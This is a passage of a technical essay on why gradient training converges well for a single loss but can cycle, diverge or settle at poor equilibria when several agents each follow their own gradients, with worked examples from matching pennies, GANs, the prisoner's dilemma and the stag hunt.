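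The theorems on escaping strict saddles do not cover every saddle in deeper networks. With three weights, for example, the loss is (xyz − 1)²/2, which has no curvature at the origin, so the saddle there isn't strict. Kawaguchi shows that deeper linear networks have such saddles in general.

There are also proofs for matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table, such as customers' ratings of films they have not seen, assuming that a few underlying factors explain all the entries. Ge, Lee and Ma (2016), in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum*, study tables that are symmetric about the diagonal. They prove that every local minimum recovers the full table if the known entries are a large enough random sample, no row is much larger than the rest, and the loss includes a penalty on large rows.

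Without such conditions the result can fail. Suppose the entry in row i and column j is xᵢxⱼ, and the true values of x are (1, 1, 0.1). The developer knows only four distinct entries, x₁² and x₂², which are both 1, and x₁x₃ and x₂x₃, which are both 0.1. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors on those four entries. The true values give zero loss, but (1, −1, 0) is also a local minimum, with a loss of 0.01. It gives −1 for the missing entry x₁x₂, when the correct value is 1.

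*Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (2021) uses similar constructions to show that the number of bad minima can grow exponentially with the size of the table.

There is a different reason for optimism when networks are very wide. With squared loss, the gradient of the loss is the sum of rᵢ∇fᵢ over the training examples, where rᵢ is the error on example i and ∇fᵢ is the gradient of the network's output on it. This sum is zero at a stationary point. If no ∇fᵢ there is a weighted sum of the others, every error must be zero, so the network fits the training data perfectly.

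For a network with one output, the property requires at least as many parameters as training examples. Proofs for very wide networks typically show that the property holds at a random starting point, and that the network fits the data before its parameters move far enough for the property to fail.

### Practical networks

The networks in everyday use are nonlinear, and their parameters often move a long way during training. Theorists first tried to analyse them by making strong simplifications. Kawaguchi recounts that Choromanska and colleagues (2015) related the loss of a nonlinear network to a model from physics, in which local minima become exponentially rarer as the loss rises above a certain level. But the simplified loss no longer depended on the correct outputs. Kawaguchi's own extension to nonlinear networks needs fewer assumptions, but it still assumes that whether a unit is active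 does not depend on the input, which is untrue of real networks.

The survey *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) calls it an initial hypothesis that every local minimum in practical networks is global. This is false as a universal statement, and a single unit provides a counterexample. Suppose the unit outputs its weight w if w is positive and zero otherwise, and the correct output is 1. For any negative w, the output is zero, the loss is 1/2 and the gradient is zero. Training that starts there never changes w, although w = 1 would give zero loss.

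Suppose the network adds up the outputs of 100 such units, each starting with a weight that is equally likely to be positive or negative. Training gets stuck in this way only if all 100 start negative, which has a probability below one in 10³⁰. The bad minima still exist, but training almost never ends in one.

Jin and colleagues report that, in practice, the local minima that gradient methods find tend to perform well on test data. This observation comes from networks and tasks that people have chosen partly because they train well, so it may not carry over to every new problem. It is still strong evidence for premise 2, which claims only that local optima are usually good enough.

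### Steps that are too large for the descent lemma

Practical training also breaks the conditions of the descent lemma. On a loss with constant curvature L, gradient descent diverges when the step size is larger than 2/L. For example, the loss 5θ² has L = 10, and a step size of 0.25 multiplies θ by −1.5 at every step.

Descent can recover from too large a step size when the curvature varies. In one run of the two-weight network, descent starts at x = 3 and y = 0.3 with a step size of 0.25. The curvature near a minimum is about x² + y², here roughly 9.1, which is above the limit of 2/0.25 = 8. The loss rises from 0.005 to about 0.4 over twelve steps as the output swings to either side of the target. These swings bring the two weights closer in size, which reduces the curvature. The loss then falls, and descent settles at about x = 2.55 and y = 0.39, where the loss is zero and the curvature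 is about 6.7.

Neural networks often train in a similar regime, called the edge of stability. The curvature climbs to around 2/η and stays near it, while the loss fluctuates from step to step but falls over longer stretches. The descent lemma therefore doesn't explain much of the progress practitioners see. This weakens the proof more than the premise, because the loss does eventually fall, and the developer can check this.

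### Equal losses, different behaviour

Two solutions can have almost the same loss and still behave differently on new data. In the matrix example, the solution that gave the right answer for a missing entry and the one that gave the opposite answer differed in loss by only 0.01. Developers normally guard against this by measuring error on data they kept out of training.

The problem is more serious when the question is whether an agent is strategic. In matching pennies, every strategy is a global optimum against an opponent who tosses a fair coin. This includes always showing heads, which is fully exploitable, and an even mix of heads and tails, which is not exploitable. Testing on held-out moves from the same opponent would not reveal the difference. "Good enough" in premise 2 can therefore only mean good as measured by the loss.

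A single loss is forgiving because of three separate properties, and a game may lack any of them:

- **Progress:** small enough steps keep lowering the loss until the gradient is nearly zero.
- **Certificate:** the value of the loss shows how good the current point is.
- **Near-equivalence:** the local optima that training reaches have similar losses.

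## What happens when every agent follows its own gradient

When several agents each use gradient descent to lower their own loss, small steps no longer guarantee that those losses fall. The agents' joint updates can circle an equilibrium forever, or settle where every agent has a higher loss than at the start. Both can happen even when each agent has only one parameter.

### When gradients share a common function

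For two agents with one parameter each, x and y, the simultaneous gradient is

ξ(x, y) = (∂ℓ₁/∂x, ∂ℓ₂/∂y)

If ξ is the gradient of a single function F, both agents are in effect descending F, and the results for single losses apply to the pair. The Jacobian of ξ, a table of second derivatives, shows whether such a function exists.

| | Effect of x | Effect of y |
|---|---|---|
| **On agent 1's gradient** | ∂²ℓ₁/∂x² | ∂²ℓ₁/∂x∂y |
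| **On agent 2's gradient** | ∂²ℓ₂/∂x∂y | ∂²ℓ₂/∂y² |

If F exists, the top-right and bottom-left entries must be equal, because differentiating a smooth function by x and then y gives the same result as differentiating by y and then x. In a game, these entries come from two different losses, so they usually differ.

They are equal in the two-firm market, where each firm's loss is the negative of its profit. The Jacobian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and both firms descend

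F = q₁² + q₂² + q₁q₂ − 12q₁ − 12q₂

A lower F does not necessarily mean higher profits. When the firms start at outputs of 5 and 2, F is −45. One step of size 0.1 lowers F to −45.81, but firm 1's profit also drops from 25 to 23.5. F reaches its minimum of −48 where both firms produce 4 and each earns 16. If both produced 3, each would earn 18, but F would be higher, at −45.

For games in general, the Jacobian H is the sum of a symmetric part S = (H + Hᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part A = (H − Hᵀ)/2, where Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped. Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, credits this split to Balduzzi and colleagues (2018). If the agents are a small displacement d from a stationary point, their simultaneous gradient is approximately Sd + Ad. The vector Ad is always at right angles to d, so it moves the agents around the point.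 Only Sd can move them towards or away from it, as the gradient of an ordinary loss would.

### A game that only rotates

Suppose one agent chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. This is matching pennies if x and y are each agent's probability of playing heads minus its probability of playing tails, with the second agent trying to match the first and the first trying to avoid a match. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0, where both agents play heads and tails with equal probability.

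The simultaneous gradient is (y, −x), and its Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The symmetric part is zero, so there is no pull towards the equilibrium at all. A step of size α gives

(x, y) ← (x − αy, y + αx)

Letcher and colleagues use this game to show that naive learning can fail. The squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + α² at each step. With α = 0.1, the distance itself grows by about 0.5% per step, so it goes from 1 to about 1.64 in 100 steps if we ignore for now that a bias cannot exceed 1.

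Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but never turn it inwards. A thousand steps of size 0.01 go about as far around the circle as those 100 steps, and the distance still grows by about 5%. If the agents take turns, so that y responds to the new x, they stay on a closed loop. When they start at (1, 0), their distance stays within about 3% of its starting value.

In matching pennies, an agent's exploitability equals the absolute value of its bias. Two agents that start a distance of 0.1 from even odds take about 460 simultaneous gradient steps, with a step size of 0.1, to reach a distance of 1. After that, each agent swings between playing heads nearly always and playing tails nearly always. At either extreme, it would lose close to a penny a round to an opponent who knew its current strategy.

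No common function F could decrease all the way around such a loop, because F would have to return to its starting value. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, treat this as the basic difference between learning in games and ordinary optimisation. Gradient play in a game can have periodic orbits, while descent on one function with small enough steps cannot.

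A small change to the update cures the problem here. In the extragradient method, both agents take a trial step, compute their gradients at the trial point, and then apply those gradients from where they began. For this game the result is

(x, y) ← ((1 − α²)x − αy, (1 − α²)y + αx)

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 1 − α² + α⁴. With α = 0.1, 100 steps shrink the distance from 1 to about 0.61. The optimistic gradient method avoids the trial step by using twice the current gradient minus the previous one, and it ends at about the same distance. Both methods are known to converge in zero-sum games.

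Each agent in these methods still uses only its own loss. The extragradient method lets an agent respond to the other agent's predicted next parameters, but the agent ignores its own influence on the other's next step. The method therefore departs only mildly from standard training, much less than opponent shaping does.

### Potential games and monotone games

Games with a common function F are called potential games. In these games, gradient play with small steps converges under the same conditions as gradient descent on a single loss. The linear market is one example, and any game in which all agents have the same loss is another.

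A game is monotone if, for any two joint settings θ and θ′,

(ξ(θ) − ξ(θ′)) · (θ − θ′) ≥ 0

Roughly, the symmetric part of the Jacobian never pushes the agents away from the equilibrium. If the left side of the inequality is always at least μ‖θ − θ′‖² for some positive μ, the game is strongly monotone, and gradient play with small enough steps converges to the game's only equilibrium. Mazumdar and colleagues cite Rosen (1965) for this class and Monderer and Shapley (1996) for potential games.

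The game xy is monotone, but the left side of the monotonicity condition is always zero, which is too weak to make plain gradient play converge. Adding ax²/2 to one agent's loss and ay²/2 to the other's makes the game strongly monotone with μ = a. With a = 0.5, each step of size 0.1 shrinks the distance to the equilibrium by about 4.5%. With a = 0.01, the same step size makes the distance grow, and the agents converge only if the step size is below about 0.02. Rotation therefore limits how fast agents can learn even in games where small enough steps guarantee convergence.

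Letcher notes that in a strictly convex game, the length of the simultaneous gradient falls at every small step and can replace the loss as a measure of progress. Few applications of neural networks meet this condition, because a network's loss is rarely convex even in its own parameters.

### Settling where everyone is worse off

Agents can converge to a bad result. For example, in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each agent's payoff might be 3 times the other's probability of cooperating minus its own. If both cooperate with probability 0.9, each expects 2.7 − 0.9 = 1.8. The gradient of each agent's payoff with respect to its own probability is −1, so a step of size 0.1 lowers both probabilities to 0.8.

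Each agent gains 0.1 from its own step and loses 0.3 from the other's, so both payoffs fall to 1.6. The next step has the same effect. After nine steps both agents always defect and earn nothing.

The gradient dynamics do not rotate because this is a potential game. Its potential function is the sum of the two agents' cooperation probabilities, which gradient descent minimises efficiently.

So describes the same pattern among agents that share a computer. When the machine has idle time, each agent gains by sending more jobs. Eventually the machine spends most of its time switching between jobs, and every agent gets less done. That state is stable because any agent that cut back alone would be slightly worse off.

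Economists and computer scientists measure such losses by the price of anarchy, which is the total loss at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. In the prisoner's dilemma with jail terms it is 2, because the suspects serve four years in total instead of the possible two. In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) let agents learn how much weight to give one another's losses. Each agent began by giving weight only to its own loss, and the method improved the outcome for every agent in several social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma and a road network.

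In the dilemma above, an agent that puts a weight w on the other's payoff and 1 − w on its own has a gradient of 4w − 1, so it learns to cooperate if w is above a quarter. But such an agent no longer follows the gradient of its own payoff, so its cooperation does not come from standard training.

### What regret guarantees

Even if an agent never settles, its learning rule can have no regret, which means that the agent's average shortfall per round against the best single action in hindsight shrinks to zero or below as the number of rounds grows.

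Gradient descent achieves this in matching pennies when the step size is small. Let xₜ and yₜ be the biases in round t. For any fixed bias u, one step by the minimising agent changes its squared distance from u by at most

−2α yₜ(xₜ − u) + α² yₜ²

The product yₜ(xₜ − u) is how much the agent lost in that round by playing xₜ instead of u. A large loss therefore moves the agent much closer to u, which can happen only a limited number of times. Squared distances between biases never exceed 4, so summing over T rounds gives an average regret of at most 2/(αT) + α/2. For 10,000 rounds and a step size of 0.02, this is 0.02 of a penny per round. The same bound holds for the maximising agent.

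Write x̄ and ȳ for the average biases over all rounds. The best fixed reply to ȳ would have earned the minimising agent |ȳ| per round, and the best fixed reply to x̄ would have earned the other |x̄|. The game is zero-sum, so what the agents actually earned cancels when the two regrets are added, and

|x̄| + |ȳ| = sum of the average regrets ≤ 0.04

Both average strategies are therefore within two percentage points of even odds, but the current strategies can be far from even. Agents that start at (1, 0) keep swinging between playing heads almost always and playing tails almost always, completing a cycle about every 314 rounds.

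So and Ma (2025), in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, distinguish time-averaged convergence, which these agents achieve, from last-iterate convergence, in which the strategies themselves approach an equilibrium. The distinction affects what a developer can safely release, because the final network may be easy to exploit, while a program that picks a saved network at random before each game plays close to the average strategy. Averaging the networks' parameters is not a reliable alternative, because the resulting network may not play the average strategy.

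In matching pennies, standard training produces a strategy that is hard to exploit, as long as the developer keeps the whole history. The proof requires the agent's expected loss to be linear, or at least convex, in that agent's own parameters. This holds when the parameters are a bias or a list of action probabilities, but not when they are the weights of a typical neural network.

With more than two players, or payoffs that do not sum to zero, low regret leads to a weaker result, an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no player would gain on average by committing beforehand to one fixed action while the others followed the distribution. If every agent has low regret, the record of their joint play is approximately such a distribution, because low regret means that no fixed action would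 have done much better on average against the others' play.

A no-regret guarantee can be weak. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors both repeat the sequence rock, paper, scissors in step, so every round is a tie. Neither player has any regret, because any fixed throw would also have broken even. Yet either could win every round by noticing the pattern.

A correlated equilibrium rules this out because it requires that no player would gain by deviating, even after learning which action the distribution has selected for them. A player told to throw rock would know that the other was also throwing rock, and would gain by switching to paper. Garrido-Merchán warns that researchers often credit no-regret self-play with reaching correlated equilibria when it only reaches coarse correlated equilibria. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both kinds of equilibrium consist of mutual defection,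 because any cooperation leaves regret.

### Three impossibility theorems

Perhaps a cleverer update would always converge. Three theorems limit that hope, under assumptions that differ a good deal.

*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) considers uncoupled rules that change strategies smoothly in continuous time, without randomness. Each player's rate of change depends only on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs. Players need not be trying to increase their payoffs. A rule counts as convergent only if it reaches the equilibrium from every starting point and small displacements from the equilibrium shrink exponentially.

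One of their proofs uses a three-player game from James Jordan in which each player has two actions. Player 1 tries to choose a different action from player 2, player 2 from player 3, and player 3 from player 1. A player who succeeds earns 1. In the only equilibrium, every player chooses each action with probability 1/2.

If player 3's reward for succeeding with the first action rises to 1.1, player 3 will mix only when both actions give it the same expected reward. This requires player 1 to choose its first action with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4%. The new equilibrium therefore has player 1 at 52.4% and the others at 50%, and a convergent rule must leave these probabilities unchanged. Player 1's rule takes no account of player 3's payoffs, so it must also leave player 1's probability unchanged at this combination in the original game.

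The same reasoning works for every probability near 50%. When the other players are at even odds, changing player 1's own probability therefore does not affect player 1's movement, and the same is true for players 2 and 3. So every diagonal entry in the learning rule's Jacobian is zero.

The diagonal entries of a matrix have the same sum as its eigenvalues, whose real parts are the rates at which small displacements grow or shrink. If displacements shrink in one direction, they must grow in another, so the equilibrium cannot attract play from every direction. This contradicts the assumption that the rule converges.

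Any uncoupled rule therefore fails to converge to a Nash equilibrium in at least one game in a family containing Jordan's game and the games very close to it. But Hart and Mas-Colell also list what uncoupled rules can do. Some converge in all two-player zero-sum games or all two-player potential games, where players can infer something about each other's payoffs from their own. Others reach correlated equilibria. Still others stay close to a Nash equilibrium most of the time but repeatedly move away from it.

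Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove prove in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) that in some games no continuous rule converges to the Nash equilibria, even if the rule is coupled and so can use every player's payoffs. The proof depends on a particular game with three actions per player and on a demanding definition of convergence, as Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras explain in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026).

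The game is degenerate because some mixed strategy has more best responses than the number of actions it uses. This requires a numerical coincidence that almost all games lack. The definition of convergence requires every equilibrium to be a resting point. It also requires a quantity that falls whenever play is away from equilibrium and has the same value at all equilibria connected to one another.

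The proof fails without either assumption. A trivial counterexample is to choose one equilibrium and move straight towards it, which converges in every non-degenerate game. This rule is impractical, because computing the direction of even one step is as hard as finding an equilibrium, and nobody knows an efficient method for that.

Biggar and colleagues therefore conjecture that the real barrier is computational. They suggest that if a rule always converged and each of its steps was quick to compute, then every problem in PPAD, a class that includes finding Nash equilibria, would have an efficient solution. Most computer scientists doubt that such solutions exist. The conjecture is unproven, and Biggar and colleagues give reasons to think that the usual kind of proof will not settle it.

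Letcher turns from finite games to losses that are arbitrary smooth functions of the agents' parameters, as with neural networks. His theorem covers any algorithm that meets two conditions:

- It stops only where the simultaneous gradient is zero.
- From almost every starting point, it avoids strict maxima, where both agents could lower their losses by moving in any direction.

He then constructs a two-player game whose only stationary point is a strict maximum. Both losses grow without limit as the parameters do, and a single loss with this property would have a minimum. In this game, any algorithm that meets the conditions either drives both losses to infinity or keeps moving forever within a bounded region.

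A simpler example of his shows how the trap works. One agent minimises

xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4

and the other maximises it. Near the origin the squared terms push both agents outwards. Far away the fourth powers pull them back in, and the term xy keeps them turning. Letcher proves that with small steps plain gradient descent, the extragradient method, the optimistic method and several others, including some that shape opponents, all keep moving without converging from almost every start.

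As a corollary, no continuous quantity can measure progress in these games for any algorithm that meets the conditions and keeps its parameters bounded. Letcher also builds games in which the region that leads to a strict minimum can be made as small as one likes, even though the game has no other stationary point.

He attributes the failure more to the games than to the algorithms, because the games have no satisfactory point at which to stop. He leaves open whether such cycles arise in the large games that practitioners care about. His theorem, like the other two, therefore supports premise 3 only as a claim about what may happen.

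### When failing to converge is a good sign

Failing to converge to a particular equilibrium can also be good for the players. Suppose two drivers approach each other and each chooses a side of the road. Both want to choose matching sides, so both maximise xy, where x and y are their biases towards one of the sides. Choosing either side with equal probability is again an equilibrium, with an expected payoff of 0. But if both biases start at 0.1, each gradient step of size 0.1 multiplies them by 1.1. Within 25 steps, the drivers settle on one side and each earns 1.

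So and Ma generalise this contrast. In a finite game, a player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so the diagonal blocks of the game's Jacobian are zero and the eigenvalues add up to zero. A mixed equilibrium therefore cannot attract gradient learners from every direction. At best they circle it, which requires all the eigenvalues to be purely imaginary. So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable if the eigenvalues stay purely imaginary however each player rescales its own gradient. The mixed equilibrium of matching pennies is uniformly stable, unlike that of the drivers' game.

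One proof shows that if a mixed equilibrium and the strategies around it are uniformly stable, no nearby change of strategies would make all players strictly better off, up to a qualification about which payoffs count. Players can get as close as they like to an equilibrium of this kind by moving part of the way towards a smoothed best response in each round, where smoothing keeps every action's probability above zero. The error after T rounds shrinks as 1/√T, so ten times the precision takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

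If a mixed equilibrium is not uniformly stable, some versions of this rule will never settle near it. On this view, the convergence that Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem rules out includes convergence to equilibria that the players would do well to leave.

The qualification is large, however, because So and Ma count only the part of a player's payoff that its own choice can affect. Suppose that in matching pennies each player also receives 3 times the other's bias towards heads. Neither player controls its own bonus, so the gradients are unchanged and even odds are still uniformly stable, with an expected payoff of 0 for each player. If both always showed heads, the matcher would earn 4 and the mismatcher 2, but gradient learners would keep circling even odds and never reach that outcome.

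The prisoner's dilemma is a dilemma because of benefits of this kind, which each player can only give to the other. Its equilibrium is also strict, meaning that a player who deviates from it alone always does worse, and So and Ma point out that learning can stabilise at strict equilibria that are bad for everyone. Their result is reassuring about players who randomise, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation.

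### Generative adversarial networks

Machine learning researchers ran into these problems with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces artificial data, such as images, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish it from real data. For several years GANs produced some of the most realistic artificial images, but they were notoriously difficult to train.

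This rotation occurs even in a very simple GAN. Suppose every real data point is the number 0, the generator outputs a single number x, and the discriminator scores each input by multiplying it by a number y. The discriminator adjusts y to maximise the score of generated data minus the score of real data, which is xy, and the generator adjusts x to minimise it. When both take gradient steps simultaneously, the point (x, y) spirals outwards, as in matching pennies.

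In larger GANs, the same chase can take the form of mode hopping, where the generator produces only one kind of output until the discriminator learns to reject it, then switches to another. Letcher and colleagues tested for this with data drawn from several separate clusters. Simultaneous gradient descent failed entirely, while their method, which adds a correction for the other network's learning, covered all the clusters. It did at least as well as Consensus Optimisation, a method designed for such games.

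Practitioners found remedies that need less computation. One is to penalise the discriminator when its output changes too sharply with its input. In the tiny GAN, a penalty of y²/2 on the discriminator turns the spiral inwards, and with a step size of 0.1 the distance from equilibrium eventually shrinks by about 5% per step. The penalty doesn't move the equilibrium, because the discriminator's best slope there is already zero. Regularised self-play applies similar damping to games such as poker. Other common remedies are to train the two networks at different speeds and to use a running average of the generator's parameters, which smooths out the oscillation.

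Diffusion models have since replaced GANs for most image generation. Developers add random noise to real images and train one network to predict the noise, typically with squared error as the loss. This network has no opponent, so its loss again measures progress.

The history of GANs gives some support to both sides. Developers made simultaneous gradient training work on networks with millions of parameters, far outside the conditions of any convergence theorem. But this took years of adjustments, and most of the field switched to models trained on a single loss once those produced better images. The adjustments were possible because one developer controlled both networks and could judge the results by looking at the images. Rival firms that train pricing programs against each other have no common developer to add a penalty or slow one side down.

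## Why a local equilibrium guarantees less than a local optimum

Gradient learners in a game sometimes converge. When training minimises a single loss, convergence is usually a good sign, because the loss measures how good the final point is and most points where training converges are about equally good. In a game, the learners can converge to a point where each learner's gradient is zero but one gets its worst possible payoff, or where all of them get lower payoffs than they would at another equilibrium.

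### Kinds of local equilibrium

Confirming a Nash equilibrium means comparing each agent's strategy with every alternative, which is out of reach for a network with millions of parameters. Researchers therefore use conditions that involve only small changes:

- **Local Nash equilibrium:** no agent can do better by a small change to its own parameters while the others stay as they are.
- **First-order local Nash equilibrium:** no agent's own gradient gives it anywhere to go, because the gradient is zero or leads out of the allowed range.
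- **Stable stationary point:** the simultaneous gradient is zero, and gradient play with small steps returns to the point after a small disturbance.
- **Local minimax point:** one agent commits first and the other replies, and neither can do better by a small change given that order of play.

With one loss the differences rarely matter, because gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to a strict saddle. In a game they matter a great deal. Suppose agent 1 chooses x to minimise the following function and agent 2 chooses y to maximise it:

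f(x, y) = x² + 2xy + y²/2

Both gradients are zero at (0, 0), so this is a first-order local Nash equilibrium, but it is not a local Nash equilibrium because agent 2 would gain by moving in either direction if agent 1 stayed at 0. Gradient play still converges to it. With a step size of 0.1, the distance to (0, 0) eventually shrinks by about 4% per step. When agent 2 moves to y, agent 1 moves towards x = −y, where agent 2's gain of y²/2 becomes a loss of the same size.

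This game belongs to a family that Mazumdar and colleagues use to prove that gradient play can settle at points that are not equilibria. They regard such points as artefacts of the algorithm with questionable relevance to the game. That seems too harsh here, because if agent 2 had to commit to a value of y before agent 1 replied, its best choice would be exactly 0. When each agent has a single parameter, every stable stationary point of a zero-sum game, apart from borderline cases, is either a local Nash equilibrium or can be explained in the same way, with one of the agents committing first.

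Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, propose the local minimax point for games in which the minimiser moves first and the maximiser replies. At such a point, the maximiser's choice is a local best reply, and the minimiser cannot gain from a small change to its choice once the maximiser has made a small adjustment in response. They argue that most machine learning applications, including GANs, have an order of play.

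They also prove that, under mild conditions, the stable limit points of gradient descent ascent are exactly the local minimax points, apart from degenerate ones. This match depends on the agents' learning speeds. In the example, (0, 0) makes sense only with the maximiser as leader, so it is not a local minimax point. It is still stable when both agents learn at the same speed, but it repels them if agent 2's steps are more than twice as long as agent 1's.

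### Equilibria that gradient play leaves

Gradient play can also move away from a perfectly good equilibrium. Let two agents have the losses

ℓ₁ = x²/2 + 2xy + 3y²

ℓ₂ = y²/2 + 2xy + 3x²

Both losses are zero at (0, 0) and positive everywhere else, so no outcome could be better for either agent. But agent 1's gradient is x + 2y and agent 2's is y + 2x. If x is slightly positive and y is negative by the same amount, each gradient step moves both further from zero. With a step size of 0.1, the gap between x and y grows by 10% per step. Agents that start at (0.1, 0) have losses of 0.005 and 0.03, and after 50 steps both losses are about 52.

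A single optimiser controlling both parameters would go straight to (0, 0), whichever loss it minimised. Two separate learners move away from that point because each agent's gradient omits the part of its loss that only the other agent controls. For agent 1, that part is 3y².

Mazumdar and colleagues prove that learners who start at random have zero probability of converging to this type of equilibrium, which is a strict saddle of the joint dynamics. The result also holds with noisy gradients. The same mathematics applies to a single loss, where escaping saddle points helps the learner, but with several learners, escaping them can lead away from the outcome they would all choose.

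The results differ by type of game. The table covers equilibria where each agent's loss curves upwards in its own parameters, and leaves out degenerate cases.

| Type of game | Does every such equilibrium attract nearby learners? | Is every stable stationary point a local Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | Yes | No |
| Potential | No | Yes |
| General-sum | No | No |

The table does not cover matching pennies because each player's expected payoff has no curvature in that player's own probability of playing heads. This is also why learners circle the equilibrium.

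In potential games, the equilibria that learners avoid are saddles of the common function, and the learners usually go on to reach a lower value of it. In other general-sum games, there may be no better point for them to reach. Mazumdar and colleagues tested how often policy-gradient learners would avoid a Nash equilibrium in games where two players steer the same simple system, each with a linear policy and a quadratic cost. For each choice of costs, they drew 1,000 random systems and computed a Nash equilibrium for each system. With some choices of costs, about a quarter of the games had an equilibrium that the learners would almost surely avoid. These were full Nash equilibria, not just local ones. With a single player, policy gradient is known to find the optimum in this kind of problem.

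They expect such equilibria to be very common in more complicated games. Their experiment doesn't test that, and the share depended strongly on the costs.

### A game where learners settle at the worst point

The MIT lectures use a small game to show that equilibria may not exist. Player 1 chooses a number x₁ and player 2 chooses a number x₂, both between −1 and 1. Player 2 pays player 1 the amount (x₁ − x₂)², so player 1 wants the numbers to be far apart and player 2 wants them to be close together.

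No pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium. Player 2's best response is to copy x₁, which leaves player 1 with a payoff of 0. But player 1 can always get at least 1 by moving to whichever end is further from x₂.

This does not show up in the players' gradients. When x₁ = x₂, both gradients are zero, so every such point is a first-order local Nash equilibrium. There are no others, because player 2's gradient points towards x₁ whenever x₁ and x₂ differ.

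Gradient play converges to these points. Suppose the players start at x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 0, with a step size of 0.1. At each step, player 1 moves 0.02 to the right to get away and player 2 moves 0.02 to the right to catch up, until player 1 reaches the end of the range after 45 steps. Player 2 then closes a fifth of the remaining gap at each step, so both converge to 1. Player 1 earns nothing there, although it could jump to −1 and earn 4.

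At this point the certificate property fails for both players. Player 2's training loss is zero, the lowest possible value, but its strategy of always playing 1 is as exploitable as any in the game. An opponent who knows this strategy can win 4, compared with 1 in equilibrium, so its exploitability is 3.

A developer can estimate exploitability by freezing a player's policy and training an attacker against it. Here the attack succeeds from any x₁ below 1, because gradient ascent ends at −1 and wins 4. An attacker that starts at exactly 1 has a zero gradient and stays there, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a policy is safe. Adversaries trained against strong Go programs have shown that exploitability matters in practice.

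The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Player 1 plays 1 or −1 with equal probability and player 2 plays 0. Player 2 then loses 1 per round, and would lose 1 + x₂² on average with any other choice of x₂. Player 1 can win at most 1 per round when x₂ = 0, so neither player gains by changing strategy.

Ordinary gradient learners can find this equilibrium if player 1's policy is able to randomise. Let player 1 choose only between the two ends, and let m be its probability of playing 1 minus its probability of playing −1. Its expected payoff is

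1 + x₂² − 2mx₂

Gradient play now spirals in to m = 0 and x₂ = 0, even from the corner where the players got stuck before. With a step size of 0.1, the distance to that point shrinks by about 8% per step in the long run. The update rule is unchanged, so the earlier failure came from a policy that could only make one fixed choice.

Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a mixed equilibrium exists whenever payoffs are continuous and each player's set of strategies is closed and bounded. This equilibrium may require mixing infinitely many strategies, according to MIT's slides. If the strategy sets are unbounded, there may be no equilibrium of any kind. For example, a game in which two players each name a number and the larger one wins has no equilibrium, because any number can be beaten by a larger one.

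### The stag hunt

In a zero-sum game, all Nash equilibria give a player the same payoff, so players have no reason to prefer one over another. In other games, the payoffs can differ between equilibria. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
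|---|---|---|
| **Hunter chooses stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunter chooses hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither player has a reason to leave the better outcome once they are there.

If the hunters choose stag with probabilities p and q, the first hunter's expected payoff is 4pq + 3(1 − p). The gradient with respect to p is 4q − 3, so the first hunter moves towards stag only if its partner hunts stag more than three quarters of the time. The second hunter's gradient is 4p − 3. When both follow their gradients in small steps, the difference between p and q shrinks and their sum moves away from 3/2. They reach the better equilibrium, where both hunt stag, if p + q starts above 3/2, which is true of only 1/8 of starting points.

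A single optimiser that controls both probabilities and maximises the summed payoff, 8pq − 3p − 3q + 6, has gradients of 8q − 3 with respect to p and 8p − 3 with respect to q. It reaches the better equilibrium if p + q starts above 3/4, which is true of about 72% of starting points. Its gradient for p includes an extra 4q, the benefit to the partner, which an own-gradient learner leaves out.

The single optimiser still fails from 28% of starting points, so having one objective does not guarantee a good optimum, even in such a small problem. But its developer can compare a run that ended with a total of 6 with one that ended with 8, and keep the better one. The chance that ten random starts all fail is about three in a million for the single optimiser and about 26% for pairs of own-gradient learners. If the learners are separately owned, there may also be nobody who can rerun them all and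 choose the best result.

These proportions depend on the payoffs. If a hare were worth 1 instead of 3, own-gradient learners would reach the better equilibrium from 7/8 of starting points.

Exploration makes agents even more likely to reach the safer equilibrium. Game theorists call an equilibrium risk-dominant if, roughly, it is more robust than the alternative to doubt about what the partner will do. In the stag hunt, a hunter whose partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects a payoff of 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so hunting hare is risk-dominant. Garrido-Merchán's 2026 reference monograph includes the result that noisy independent learning selects the risk-dominant equilibrium over the one with the highest payoffs.

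In a simple model, each hunter responds to the partner's last 20 choices, and each choice has a 10% chance of being a random mistake. If both are hunting stag, one hunter switches to hare when the partner makes at least six mistakes in those 20 choices, which has a probability of about 1% and so will happen before long. If both are hunting hare, a switch to stag needs at least 16 mistakes, which has a probability below one in a trillion.

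This outcome is a failure of coordination, and better optimisation of each hunter's own payoff would not fix it. It is not evidence that the learners lack strategic ability in the sense of being hard to exploit. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the partner does, so hare is a sensible response to an unreliable partner.

### What the hardness theorem proves

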